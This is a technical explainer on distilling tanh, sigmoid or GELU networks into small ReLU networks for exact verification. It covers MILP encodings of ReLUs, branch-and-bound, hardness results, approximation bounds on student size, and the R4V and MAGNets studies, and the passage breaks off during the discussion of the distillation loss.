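# Distilling smooth-activation neural networks into small ReLU networks for exact verification

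## Why exact verifiers need ReLU networks, and what distillation offers

Neural network verification means proving mathematically what a trained network does on every input in a given region. For an image classifier, the statement to prove might be that changing each pixel value of a photograph by up to 1/255 never changes the predicted class. For a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, it might be that the network never recommends a turn towards a nearby aircraft. Testing can check such a statement at only finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all the inputs in the region.

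Exact methods for finding these proofs exist for networks built from a simple unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Many trained networks use curved units such as tanh, sigmoid or GELU, for which no known exact method works in general. To work around this with distillation, an engineer trains a smaller ReLU network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the original network (the teacher), then runs the exact verifier on the student.

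### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network passes its input x through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to each entry of the result:

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, h⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(z⁽ⁱ⁾), with h⁽⁰⁾ = x.

Each entry is a neuron, or unit, and z is its input. The last layer usually omits σ. Without activation functions, the network would be a single linear map, which is trivial to analyse, so the difficulty of verification comes from σ.

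The ReLU, max(0, z), outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh are S-shaped curves that level off at both ends. GELU, common in language models, is z · ½(1 + erf(z/√2)), where erf is the error function. Its graph resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. The sigmoid, tanh and GELU are smooth activations, and no finite set of straight pieces reproduces any of them exactly.

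A property is a statement that every input in a given region, called the verification region, produces an output in a given set. The usual example is classifier robustness, where the region is a small box around one image and the property is that the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the box. The margin is the distance by which the worst output satisfies the property.

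Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always terminates. An exact verifier is both, so given enough time it either proves the property or returns a counterexample. An incomplete verifier works with a larger set that contains all the outputs the network can produce. If that whole set lies within the outputs the property allows, the property holds. If part of it falls outside, the verifier cannot determine whether the property holds. In practice, an exact verifier can also run out of time without an answer, but more time lets it settle more cases, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

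### How a ReLU becomes a set of linear constraints

Tjeng and colleagues also give the now standard exact encoding of a ReLU. It turns verification into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industrial solvers for such problems have existed for decades.

Take one unit with input z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose that z lies between known bounds l and u, with l negative and u positive. Add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and impose four inequalities:

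- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ ua

If a = 1, the third inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the first forces y = z. The second then requires z to be non-negative. If a = 0, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the second forces y = 0. The first then requires z to be zero or negative. The encoding therefore allows exactly the points on the graph of the ReLU between l and u.

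The linear parts of the network are already linear equations. To verify a property, the user adds its negation as a constraint and asks the solver for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and the property is proved if the solver shows that no solution exists.

Some units need no binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the unit is stably active and y = z throughout the region. If u ≤ 0, it is stably inactive and y = 0. Only an unstable unit, whose input can take either sign, needs its own binary variable a.

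A very small example shows the encoding at work. Let the teacher be a single tanh unit, tanh(x), and let the student be

S(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The student's output is −1 up to x = −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays there, so it follows the shape of tanh with a gap that never exceeds about 0.24. (One tanh unit is easy to analyse directly, since it only ever increases. The example is small so that every step fits on a line.)

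Take [0, 2] as the verification region. The first unit's input, x + 1, runs from 1 to 3, so the unit is stably active and its output is y₁ = x + 1. The second unit's input, x − 1, runs from −1 to 1, so this unit is unstable. With l = −1 and u = 1 its constraints are

y₂ ≥ x − 1, y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≤ x − a, y₂ ≤ a, a ∈ {0, 1},

and the student's output is y₁ − y₂ − 1 = x − y₂. Setting a = 0 gives y₂ = 0 and restricts x to [0, 1], where the output equals x. Setting a = 1 gives y₂ = x − 1 and restricts x to [1, 2], where the output is always 1. The exact output range is [0, 1].

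Interval arithmetic, the incomplete method that needs the least computation, bounds each unit separately and then combines the extremes. Here y₁ lies in [1, 3] and y₂ in [0, 1], so the output lies between 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The range [−1, 2] is sound because it contains the true range, but it is three times as wide as the true range. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first unit and x = 2 in the second. The exact encoding can prove that S(x) ≤ 1.5 on [0, 2], which holds with a margin of 0.5, but interval arithmetic cannot because its upper bound is 2.

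### Bounds, splitting and unstable neurons

Exact verifiers still use crude methods to compute bounds, because the encoding requires values of l and u before the solver can start. The encoding is exact with any valid bounds, but tighter bounds let the verifier identify more units as stable and remove their binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use slower linear programming only for units not yet shown to be stable.

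They measured the effect of tighter bounds by verifying the same property twice on a convolutional ReLU classifier of handwritten digits, trained to be robust. With bounds computed over the small region around each test image, their exact verifier, MIPVerify, spent an average of 0.08 seconds solving the main problem and explored about two nodes of the search tree. With bounds computed over all possible images, the averages rose to 56 seconds and about 650 nodes. Tight bounds also allowed them to verify ReLU networks with more than 100,000 units, most of which were stable. The number of unstable units is therefore a much better guide to verification time than the total number of units.

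Other exact methods also branch on whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, can treat this choice as an either-or statement. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that a naive solver may have to try every combination of choices, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) reduces this burden by extending the simplex algorithm, the classical method for linear inequalities, so that a ReLU's input and output can temporarily be inconsistent. The algorithm repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair fails.

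*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) places Reluplex within a more general branch-and-bound scheme. The verifier first finds a sound bound on the output that is quick to compute. If the bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise it picks an unstable unit and creates two subproblems, one with z ≤ 0 and y = 0, the other with z ≥ 0 and y = z. These correspond to the two values of a. The verifier then computes a new bound for each subproblem. Some verifiers split the input region instead, which suits networks with few inputs.

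The student S shows why splitting helps on the wider region [−2, 2], where both of its units are unstable. A common relaxation lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program and replaces the graph of each ReLU with the triangle that encloses it. The largest output under this relaxation is 1.25, at x = 1, although the true maximum is 1, so the relaxation can't prove that S(x) ≤ 1.1. Splitting the second unit at x = 1, where its input is zero, gives two cases. For x ≥ 1, both units are active and the output is exactly 1. For x ≤ 1, the second unit contributes nothing and the first unit's input runs only from −1 to 2, which gives a tighter triangle and lowers the bound to 1. This single split therefore proves the property.

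A network with k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, and a verifier avoids most of them only if its bounds settle whole groups early. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes how loose bounds on hidden units lead to weaker relaxations, deeper branching and longer running times. Tightening those bounds during the search cut the number of subproblems by as much as 96%.

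### How hard exact verification is

Deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm can find one or rule one out in polynomial time for every network. Such an algorithm would prove that P = NP.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the problem remains NP-complete when no layer has more than four neurons, so depth alone is enough to make it hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considers networks with one hidden layer after a little random noise is added to their weights. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial on every such network. The hard cases therefore do not depend on delicate coincidences among the weights, which the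 noise would destroy.

Both results concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. The worst case also matters less for distillation, because the engineer training the student can choose one on which the search stays short.

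### Why a curved activation does not fit

The encoding above cannot represent tanh exactly, no matter how many binary variables it uses. Each assignment of values to the binary variables leaves linear constraints that describe a region with flat sides, and a finite number of binary variables gives a finite number of these regions. In an exact encoding, the regions would together form the graph of tanh and nothing else, so each would have to be a point or a straight segment on the curve. The graph contains no straight segments, so every region would be a point, and finitely many points cannot cover the curve. The same argument applies to sigmoid and GELU.

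A solver could reason about exponentials directly instead of encoding them in linear pieces, but it is not known whether any algorithm can do so exactly in general. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding properties of networks with sigmoid or tanh units is equivalent to an open problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s: whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018), a method for verifying systems with sigmoid controllers, makes a related link to Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. In November 2026 Bournez and colleagues still described decidability in this area as depending on contested hypotheses. Isac and colleagues' theorem does not cover GELU, because GELU uses the error function, which is not built from exponentials by ordinary arithmetic,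 but no general exact method is known for GELU either.

The obstacle is the demand for exactness rather than smoothness itself. Bournez and colleagues show that if the verifier may give either answer in a narrow band around the limit of the property, verifying tanh, sigmoid and GELU networks becomes NP-complete, even at width six. This is the same complexity class as for ReLU networks.

### What current verifiers do with smooth networks

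Practical verifiers for smooth networks start with imprecise bounds and then tighten them. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GenBaB, a leading method of this kind. For each unit with a curved activation function, the verifier computes two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it over the unit's input range. It passes these lines through the network to bound the output. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits some unit's input range at a point chosen in advance to keep the new lines close to the curve, then repeats the process.

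A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so once the search has split every unstable unit there, nothing is left to approximate and the procedure must end. Halving the range of a tanh unit cuts the gap between its envelopes to roughly a quarter, but the gap never closes. With enough splits, the verifier will still prove a property that holds by a comfortable margin, but it may keep splitting forever if the worst case is exactly at the limit. The gains from splitting can nevertheless be large. On a network with sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of properties verified from 4% to 60%.

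*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual competition's results for thirteen tools on 3,373 main-track instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%). It includes GenBaB and, like the other leading tools, combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. This combination can be exact on ReLU networks, but on smooth networks it is sound without being guaranteed to reach an answer.

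Progress on small ReLU networks has been considerable. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of about two minutes for each. Results for larger and smoother networks vary more:

| Benchmark | Nonlinear parts | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
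|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 13,000 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | ReLU | 3.6 million | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | ReLU | 2.5–3.8 million | 80.0% |
| Distribution shift | ReLU, sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 100% |
| Power-flow prediction | ReLU, sigmoid, trigonometric | 4,000–680,000 | 98.6% |
| Vision transformers | includes softmax | 68,000–76,000 | 61.5% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the activation function, because the benchmarks also differ in architecture, training and instance selection. The vision transformers are hard to verify despite being tiny, but their proposers had removed the cases that simple bounds could settle, along with most cases that had counterexamples. One tool, ACT, is listed with a perfect score on this benchmark, but it has so few false properties that it is a weak test of whether "verified" was the right answer.

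The table shows that smooth networks can be verified, since several tools handled every instance of the benchmark with sigmoid units. Distillation is therefore an alternative to verifying the teacher directly, and its advantage is likely to be greatest where the envelopes stay loose or where the user needs a definite answer in every case.

Relusplitter, another benchmark, rewrites an existing ReLU network as one that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. This makes the same property harder to verify. Student design therefore matters, because two students with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

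An exact verifier is exact only for an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues re-ran submitted counterexamples on a fixed software platform for this reason, and warn that cases very close to the limit of a property can be classified differently depending on the details of the arithmetic. Tools also contain bugs. The scoring counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample against α,β-CROWN and 94 against NeuralSAT, another high-ranking tool.

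### Two uses of a distilled student

Distillation changes the network instead of the verifier. The teacher computes outputs for a large set of inputs, and training adjusts the student's weights until its outputs on those inputs are close to the teacher's. The inputs need no human labels, so the engineer can draw as many from the verification region as the budget allows. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. It differs from accuracy on the task because a faithful student also reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

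The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses a closely related method. It concerns the stability of a neural controller for a quadrotor drone, whose equations of motion are nonlinear. The proposers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate those equations and used the approximation in the verification problem, so that ReLU was the only nonlinearity left. The "teacher" here is a set of physical equations rather than a network. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, both solved all 80 instances. Their stability proofs apply to the ReLU approximation of the drone's dynamics, and extending them to the original equations requires a separate argument.

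Whether a proof about the student covers the network in use depends on which network is deployed. If the student is deployed, the proof applies to it directly and the teacher is no longer needed. The student may perform its task worse if it imitates the teacher poorly, but the proof remains valid.

The other option is to keep using the teacher and treat the verified student as evidence about it, but a property proved for the student may not hold for the teacher. In the running example, an exact verifier can prove that S(x) ≥ 1 for every x in [1, 2], yet the teacher's output is below 1 throughout that interval because tanh never reaches 1. For a proof to carry over, the two outputs must differ by no more than some known ε across the whole region, and the student must satisfy the property with a margin of at least ε. A close match on sampled inputs does not establish ε, since the largest difference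 may lie between the samples. Finding ε requires bounding the teacher as well as the student, which means analyzing the curved activations that distillation was meant to avoid.

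## Choosing the size and architecture of the student

The engineer has to choose the number of layers in the student and the number of ReLUs in each layer before training. With too few ReLUs, the student cannot approximate the teacher closely however long it trains, but too many may create more cases than the verifier can search. Approximation theory gives some guidance on the lower limit. The upper limit depends on the verifier and the verification region, and engineers have mostly found it by trial and error.

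### How many linear pieces a curve needs

Take a smooth function f of one variable and cut its interval into cells of width h. On each cell [a, b], replace f with the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. At a point x inside the cell, the gap between f and the line equals ½f″(ξ)(x − a)(x − b) for some point ξ in the cell. The size of the product (x − a)(x − b) peaks at the midpoint, where it is h²/4, so

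error ≤ h² · max|f″| / 8.

For tanh, the largest value of |f″| is 4/(3√3), or about 0.77. An error of at most 0.01 therefore allows cells of width 0.32, and the interval [−2, 2] needs at most 13 of them. For an error of 0.0001 it needs at most 125. The error shrinks with the square of the cell width, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy costs about ten times as many pieces. (The student S in the running example has three pieces and an error of 0.24.)

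A ReLU network with one hidden layer can reproduce the 13-piece line exactly. One ReLU supplies the slope of the first piece, and one more at each of the 12 joins changes the slope to that of the next piece. On [−2, 2] the first ReLU is stably active and the other 12 are unstable. Only 13 of the 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of active and inactive states for these 12 units can occur, because the units switch on in order as x increases.

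Equal cells waste pieces where tanh is nearly straight. If each cell is as wide as the local curvature allows, 9 pieces are enough for an error of 0.01 and about 93 for 0.0001. *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation* (Sasao, Frenzen and Butler, 2010) studies how the number of pieces depends on the interval and the permitted error, for designers of arithmetic circuits. *Precomputable Trade-off Between Error and Breakpoints in Piecewise Linearization* (2023) considers how many breakpoints to use in mixed-integer programs, where extra breakpoints reduce the error but make the program harder to solve. Training moves a student's breakpoints to reduce the loss, but it is not guaranteed to find the best positions.

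The size of the verification region matters as much as the total number of pieces. A region of width 0.1 contains at most one breakpoint of the 13-piece line, so at most one ReLU is unstable there. A large student can therefore still be easy to verify on small boxes around individual images. This advantage does not apply to a controller whose property covers its whole operating range.

The most direct way to build a student is to replace the teacher's smooth units one at a time. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proves that M + 1 ReLUs can replace any unit whose activation is piecewise linear with M breakpoints. The depth stays the same, and the number of weights grows by a factor of at most (M + 1)². For a teacher with 300 tanh units, all with inputs between −2 and 2, approximating each unit to within 0.01 would take up to 3,900 ReLUs in total,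 and the errors of each layer would feed into the next. Distillation aims for a smaller network by imitating only the teacher's final output, which may be much simpler than one would expect from its individual units.

### How the requirement grows with the number of inputs

With several inputs, the cells become boxes. Thirteen cells per input make 169 boxes for two inputs and 371,293 for five. Yarotsky generalizes this growth to functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order n are at most 1. A ReLU network can approximate each one to within ε using about ε^(−d/n) weights, up to a logarithmic factor, with a depth that grows only as ln(1/ε). The exponent depends on the ratio of d to n, so extra smoothness offsets extra inputs. Yarotsky also proves that no single architecture of that depth can cover the whole class with substantially fewer weights. For n = 2, halving the error multiplies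 the number of weights by about 5.7 when d = 5 and by 2⁵⁰ when d = 100.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, worked out how width and depth jointly determine the error, up to logarithmic factors. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removed those factors. For functions of D inputs with smoothness s, networks with width of order N and depth of order L achieve an error of order

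(N²L² log N)^(−s/D),

and no ReLU network of comparable size does better across the whole class, unless its weights are extremely large. The product NL is roughly the number of neurons. Apart from the logarithm, then, the rate depends on how many neurons the network has and not on how they are divided between width and depth. With ten inputs and s = 2, doubling the neurons cuts the worst-case error by about a quarter in either case. On this theory the engineer is largely free to choose the shape that suits the verifier.

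That freedom is limited because the rate omits constants that depend on s and D, and the networks that attain it store information in the digits of their weights, which ordinary training is unlikely to reproduce. The results also concern the hardest function in a very large class, while a teacher is one particular function that a network of known size already computes. Yarotsky points out that real tasks usually have symmetries and hierarchical structure that narrow the class. Without that structure, distilling an image classifier with thousands of inputs would be impossible.

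Part of the theory does apply to an individual teacher. Suppose the teacher's second derivative is at least c along a straight line segment of length ℓ. If a student has M linear pieces along that segment, at least one has length ℓ/M or more, and by Yarotsky's argument the student's error on that piece is at least cℓ²/(16M²). For example, the second derivative of tanh is at least about 0.64 in absolute value between x = 0.5 and x = 1, so any student accurate to 0.0001 needs at least 10 pieces there. An engineer can estimate curvature along lines through the verification region and rule out students that are too small before training them.

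### What depth saves and what it costs the verifier

For some functions, depth saves a great many ReLUs. Yarotsky's main example is x² on [0, 1]. Three ReLUs make a "tooth" that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) + 2ReLU(x − 1).

Applying g to its own output gives two teeth, and each further application doubles the number. Write gₛ for g applied s times. Then

x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

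is exactly the line that interpolates x² on 2ᵐ equal cells, with an error of 1/4ᵐ⁺¹. Six applications give 64 pieces and an error of about 0.00006 from 18 ReLUs, plus connections that carry the earlier terms to the output. A single hidden layer needs 64 ReLUs for the same function. More generally, Yarotsky shows that a network with k hidden layers needs a number of units that grows at least as fast as ε^(−1/(2k)), whatever curved function it approximates.

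The deep network helps the verifier less than its ReLU count suggests. Each tooth in it takes inputs between 0 and 1, so the tooth's first ReLU is always active, its third is always inactive, and only the middle one is unstable. That leaves six unstable units, compared with 63 in the shallow network. But the two networks compute the same function and have the same number of cases. All 2⁶ = 64 combinations of active and inactive states can occur for the six units, and exactly 64 can occur for the shallow network's 63 units.

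Depth also loosens the bounds from interval arithmetic. The true range of every tooth is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after the first tooth, [−6, 6] after the second and [−22, 22] after the third. These bounds make all three ReLUs of each later tooth appear unstable, and the verifier needs extra computation to show that most of them are stable.

Trained students show the same tendency. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) distilled ReLU students of 5,152 to 101,888 neurons from ReLU steering networks. They bounded the students' outputs with CROWN, a sound but inexact bound-propagation method, and split the input range to tighten the bounds. At equal neuron counts, the certified bounds were 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide for deeper students as for wider ones. When a student lacked capacity, they found that widening it worked better than giving it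 larger images, because larger images also enlarge the set that the verifier has to bound.

Making a network narrow does not make it easy to verify either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is still NP-complete at width four, even for a network with a single input between 0 and 1. Networks of width one can be verified in polynomial time, while widths two and three remain open. The proof repeats a two-neuron-wide block n times to pick out 2ⁿ separate points, so a long, thin student can encode an exponential number of cases with very few neurons.

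### R4V: searching between an error limit and a time limit

Engineers who distil for reasons other than verification usually start from the teacher's architecture. *Enhancing deep learning models for time series classification via knowledge distillation* (2026) repeats the standard advice to keep the student similar to the teacher, but with fewer layers or fewer filters per layer. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) automated this approach for verification with a tool, R4V. The user specifies changes to the teacher's architecture, and R4V builds the new network and trains it to match the teacher's outputs.

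R4V has three basic operations:

- **Drop** removes chosen layers and adjusts the next ones to fit.
- **Scale** multiplies the number of neurons in a fully connected layer, the number of filters in a convolutional layer, or the height and width of the input image.
- **Linearize** removes the bypass from a residual block, a group of layers whose input is normally added back to its output.

None of these alters the activation functions. If the teacher uses smooth activations, the engineer would also have to replace them with ReLU in each layer of the student, which is simple because the student's weights are trained from scratch.

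The user sets the largest acceptable error and the longest acceptable verification time. The student must be complex enough to imitate the teacher within the error limit, but simple enough to verify within the time limit. Shriver and colleagues call the range of complexity that meets both limits the "complexity sweet spot". They recommend finding it by binary search, first dropping enough layers to halve the complexity, then checking both limits and moving up or down accordingly. Scaling then allows finer steps.

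The R4V experiments used two teachers. DAVE-2 turns camera images into a steering angle for a car and has 82,669 neurons. DroNet gives a drone a steering angle and a probability of collision, and has more than 475,000 neurons. Both teachers already used ReLU, so the experiments show the effect of changing the architecture, not of replacing smooth activations. Each property allowed every pixel of a test image to change by up to 2, and required either the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of a target or the collision verdict to stay the same. The experiments used 10 properties for DAVE-2 and 20 for DroNet.

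Two case studies used a different verifier for each pairing:

| Teacher | Verifier | Result on the teacher | Change to the architecture | Result on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Reluplex (exact) | Not supported | All 5 convolutional layers dropped | 10 true, under a minute each |
| DroNet | ERAN (not exact) | Not supported | First layers and 2 of 3 residual blocks dropped, the third linearized | 8 true, 12 "false", about 10 minutes each |
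| DAVE-2 | Neurify (not exact) | 10 unknown, 5.6 hours each | 3 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers dropped | 10 true, 41 minutes each |
| DroNet | Planet (exact) | 20 unfinished after 24 hours | First layers and 2 of 3 residual blocks dropped, input cut to 10 × 10 pixels | 1 true, 2 false, 17 unfinished |

The first two rows concern layers that the verifiers did not support. Reluplex accepted only fully connected layers, and ERAN, in the mode Shriver and colleagues used, did not accept residual blocks. Better software has since removed much of this obstacle. *DNNV* (2021) presents a tool that translates networks and properties for many verifiers. The tool raised the number of benchmarks that Planet could run from 5 to 16 out of 19. Translation does not remove the obstacle posed by smooth activations, because it cannot make tanh piecewise linear.

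ERAN's 12 "false" verdicts may mean only that the properties are unproved, because Shriver and colleagues checked whether ERAN's bounds lay within the permitted range, and ERAN is not exact. Planet is exact, so its two "false" verdicts are stronger evidence of violations.

The paper is inconsistent about the Planet experiment. Its discussion gives 10 properties and a mean of 16.5 hours to falsify one. The results table and the description of the set-up both give 20 properties, and the table gives a mean of 45,423 seconds, or 12.6 hours. If the total is 20, Planet settled only 15% of the properties on a student with 100 input pixels, compared with the teacher's 40,000.

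### What the DAVE-2 search found

The third case study searched for DAVE-2 students that met both limits. Shriver and colleagues required a mean squared error below 0.01 relative to the teacher, and a definite answer from Neurify within three hours for every property. (The teacher's own mean squared error on the driving data was 0.008.) The search went through these networks:

| Network | Neurons | Error relative to the teacher | Neurify's results on 10 properties |
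|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 itself | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown, over 3 hours each |
| All but one computing layer dropped | 11 | 0.062 | 10 verified, in seconds |
| 4 convolutional layers dropped | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 verified, under 3 hours each |
| 4 fully connected layers dropped | 81,345 | 0.008 | Neurify could not process it |
| 2 convolutional layers dropped | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 verified, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
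| 2 fully connected layers dropped | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 verified, just under 3 hours each |

Shriver and colleagues examined 16 students, three of which met both limits. Training took about 11 hours per student on average, so a search like this is feasible but takes substantial compute. They expected that stopping unpromising runs early would cut most of those runs to minutes.

A student can satisfy every property and still be inaccurate. The smallest student, with 11 neurons, satisfied all ten properties within seconds, but its error was 0.062. A student with 161 neurons and the student that Reluplex verified in the first case study had the same error. A plausible explanation is that each of the three gives nearly the same steering angle for every image. Small changes in the pixels would barely affect such a network's output, so it would satisfy a property whenever the correct angle was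 close to that output. The error limit is meant to exclude such students.

R4V measures that error only as an average over sample images. Later work tries to prove a bound on it. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) starts with a ReLU network with five layers of 1,024 neurons, trained to predict the motion of the Lorenz attractor, a standard chaotic system. It compresses this teacher into a smaller network and uses bounds from CROWN to check how much the two networks' outputs can differ.

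### Neuron count as a measure of difficulty

The DAVE-2 results suggest that neuron count is a poor guide to how easily a student can be verified. Neurify proved none of the properties for the teacher but all of them for the 81,405-neuron student, which has only 1.5% fewer neurons. Four properties remained unsettled for the 77,933-neuron student, even though it is smaller.

Both students have two layers fewer than the teacher, so depth does not explain the difference between them. They differ in the type of layer removed. A convolutional unit reads a small patch of the previous layer, while a fully connected unit reads the whole layer and so adds up the looseness in all of its bounds. That may be why removing 1,264 fully connected neurons helped more than removing 4,736 convolutional ones. Shriver and colleagues did not test this explanation, and each student was also trained separately,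 which could have affected how tight the bounds were.

The pair also shows a weakness in the binary search, which relies on verification getting steadily easier as the network shrinks. It could reject the 77,933-neuron student and never try the larger one that works. They found the larger student because they tried dropping different types of layer. They also advised users to generate several students and run several verifiers on each.

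Other work supports the view that size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes that verification problems, like SAT problems, can be very easy whatever their size. To obtain hard test cases, it ran two leading verifiers on 608 combinations of network and property and ended up with 90. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) argues that architecture and input dimension are only coarse predictors of difficulty, because they don't show whether the difficulty comes from loose relaxations or a complicated local shape. It proposes a "Difficulty Profile", a set of measurable quantities for each network and property. *Cocktail* (2021), a method for distilling controllers, emphasises the student's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input.

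Training can also change how hard a network is to verify, even when its architecture stays the same. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses one ReLU architecture, with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained in three ways on each of three image datasets. Two of the training methods are meant to make verification easier, and the benchmark has a short time limit to test whether they do.

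The number of unstable neurons remains the better guide, but the engineer can obtain it only after training. Computing it takes one pass of a fast bounding method, which needs far less computation than a full verification run. An engineer with a dozen trained students can discard those with too large an error and run the exact verifier on the rest, starting with those that have the fewest unstable neurons. This ranking is approximate because the same number of cases can come from six unstable neurons or from 63, as the two networks for x² showed.

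### Several small students in place of one

Another way to keep each verification problem small is to divide the teacher's work among several students. Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) did this in *MAGNets* for control policies, which are networks that choose an action based on a system's current state. They trained their teachers with reinforcement learning on 16 standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged robot walk. They do not report which activation function the teachers used.

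The method adds a narrow layer, called Layer-M, just before the teacher's output. Once the teacher is trained, each neuron in Layer-M gets its own student, a small ReLU network that learns to reproduce the neuron's value on states the teacher visited during and after training. Neurons that always output zero need no student. The teacher's final-layer weights then combine the students' outputs into a score for each possible action. In one task, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, four students feed three linear formulas, one for each action.

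Each student had between 4 and 16 neurons, while the teachers had 64 to 256. Together, the students used 11% of the teacher's parameters on average, with a range from 0.6% to 44%. Their rewards were within about 5% of the teacher's on most tasks and within 9% on nearly all the rest. Dey and colleagues also trained a single student of the same size as one member of the group:

| Task | Students in the group | Teacher's reward | Group's reward | Single student's reward |
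|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 500 | 500 | 97 |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 294 | 281 | −14 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,807 | 4,570 | −92 |
| InvertedPendulum | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 1 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 1 | −61.6 | −76.8 | −70 |

The groups look much better, but in most rows they have several times as many neurons as the single student. The sizes are equal only in the last two rows, where one result favors the group and the other favors the single student. A single student with as many neurons as the whole group would have been a fairer comparison. Without it, the experiment shows that small groups can imitate these teachers well, but not that dividing the work causes the improvement.

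For verification, Dey and colleagues used Sherlock, which computes the exact output range of a ReLU network by mixed-integer programming. They applied it to each student separately and then combined the ranges through the linear formulas. The second step is interval arithmetic, so the overall method is not exact. An exact verifier could avoid this loss of precision by treating the students and the formulas as one network. For the car in the valley, the four students have 64 neurons in total, so the combined network would be much smaller than the 300-neuron networks of the ACAS Xu benchmark.

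In their worked example, they divided the car's position into 18 intervals and its velocity into 14, which makes 252 cells, and computed which actions the policy could choose in each. Most cells had a single possible action, and the few with more than one could be split further. This works well for two state variables, but the Humanoid task has 376, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2³⁷⁶ cells. A smaller student makes each cell faster to check but doesn't reduce the number of cells.

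Dey and colleagues also varied the students' sizes, and the results suggest that imitation can fail abruptly as students shrink. On the Hopper task, a one-legged jumping robot, the teacher earned a reward of 1,286. The students earned 1,274 with four neurons in Layer-M, 274 with three, and 199 with two. On a lunar landing task, reducing each student from two layers of four neurons to two layers of three cut the reward from 260 to 181. An engineer looking for the smallest usable student should therefore reduce the size in small steps near the limit, since a student just below it may be useless.

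## Training the student to imitate the teacher

Once the architecture is fixed, the engineer trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, which requires choosing a loss, initial weights and training inputs. The choice of inputs matters more here than in ordinary distillation, because a proof covers every point in the verification region, while training uses only some of them.

### The distillation loss

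For a controller, or any other network that outputs plain numbers, the usual loss is the squared error between the two outputs. With a teacher T, a student S and training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, it is

(1/n) Σ ‖S(xᵢ) − T(xᵢ)‖².

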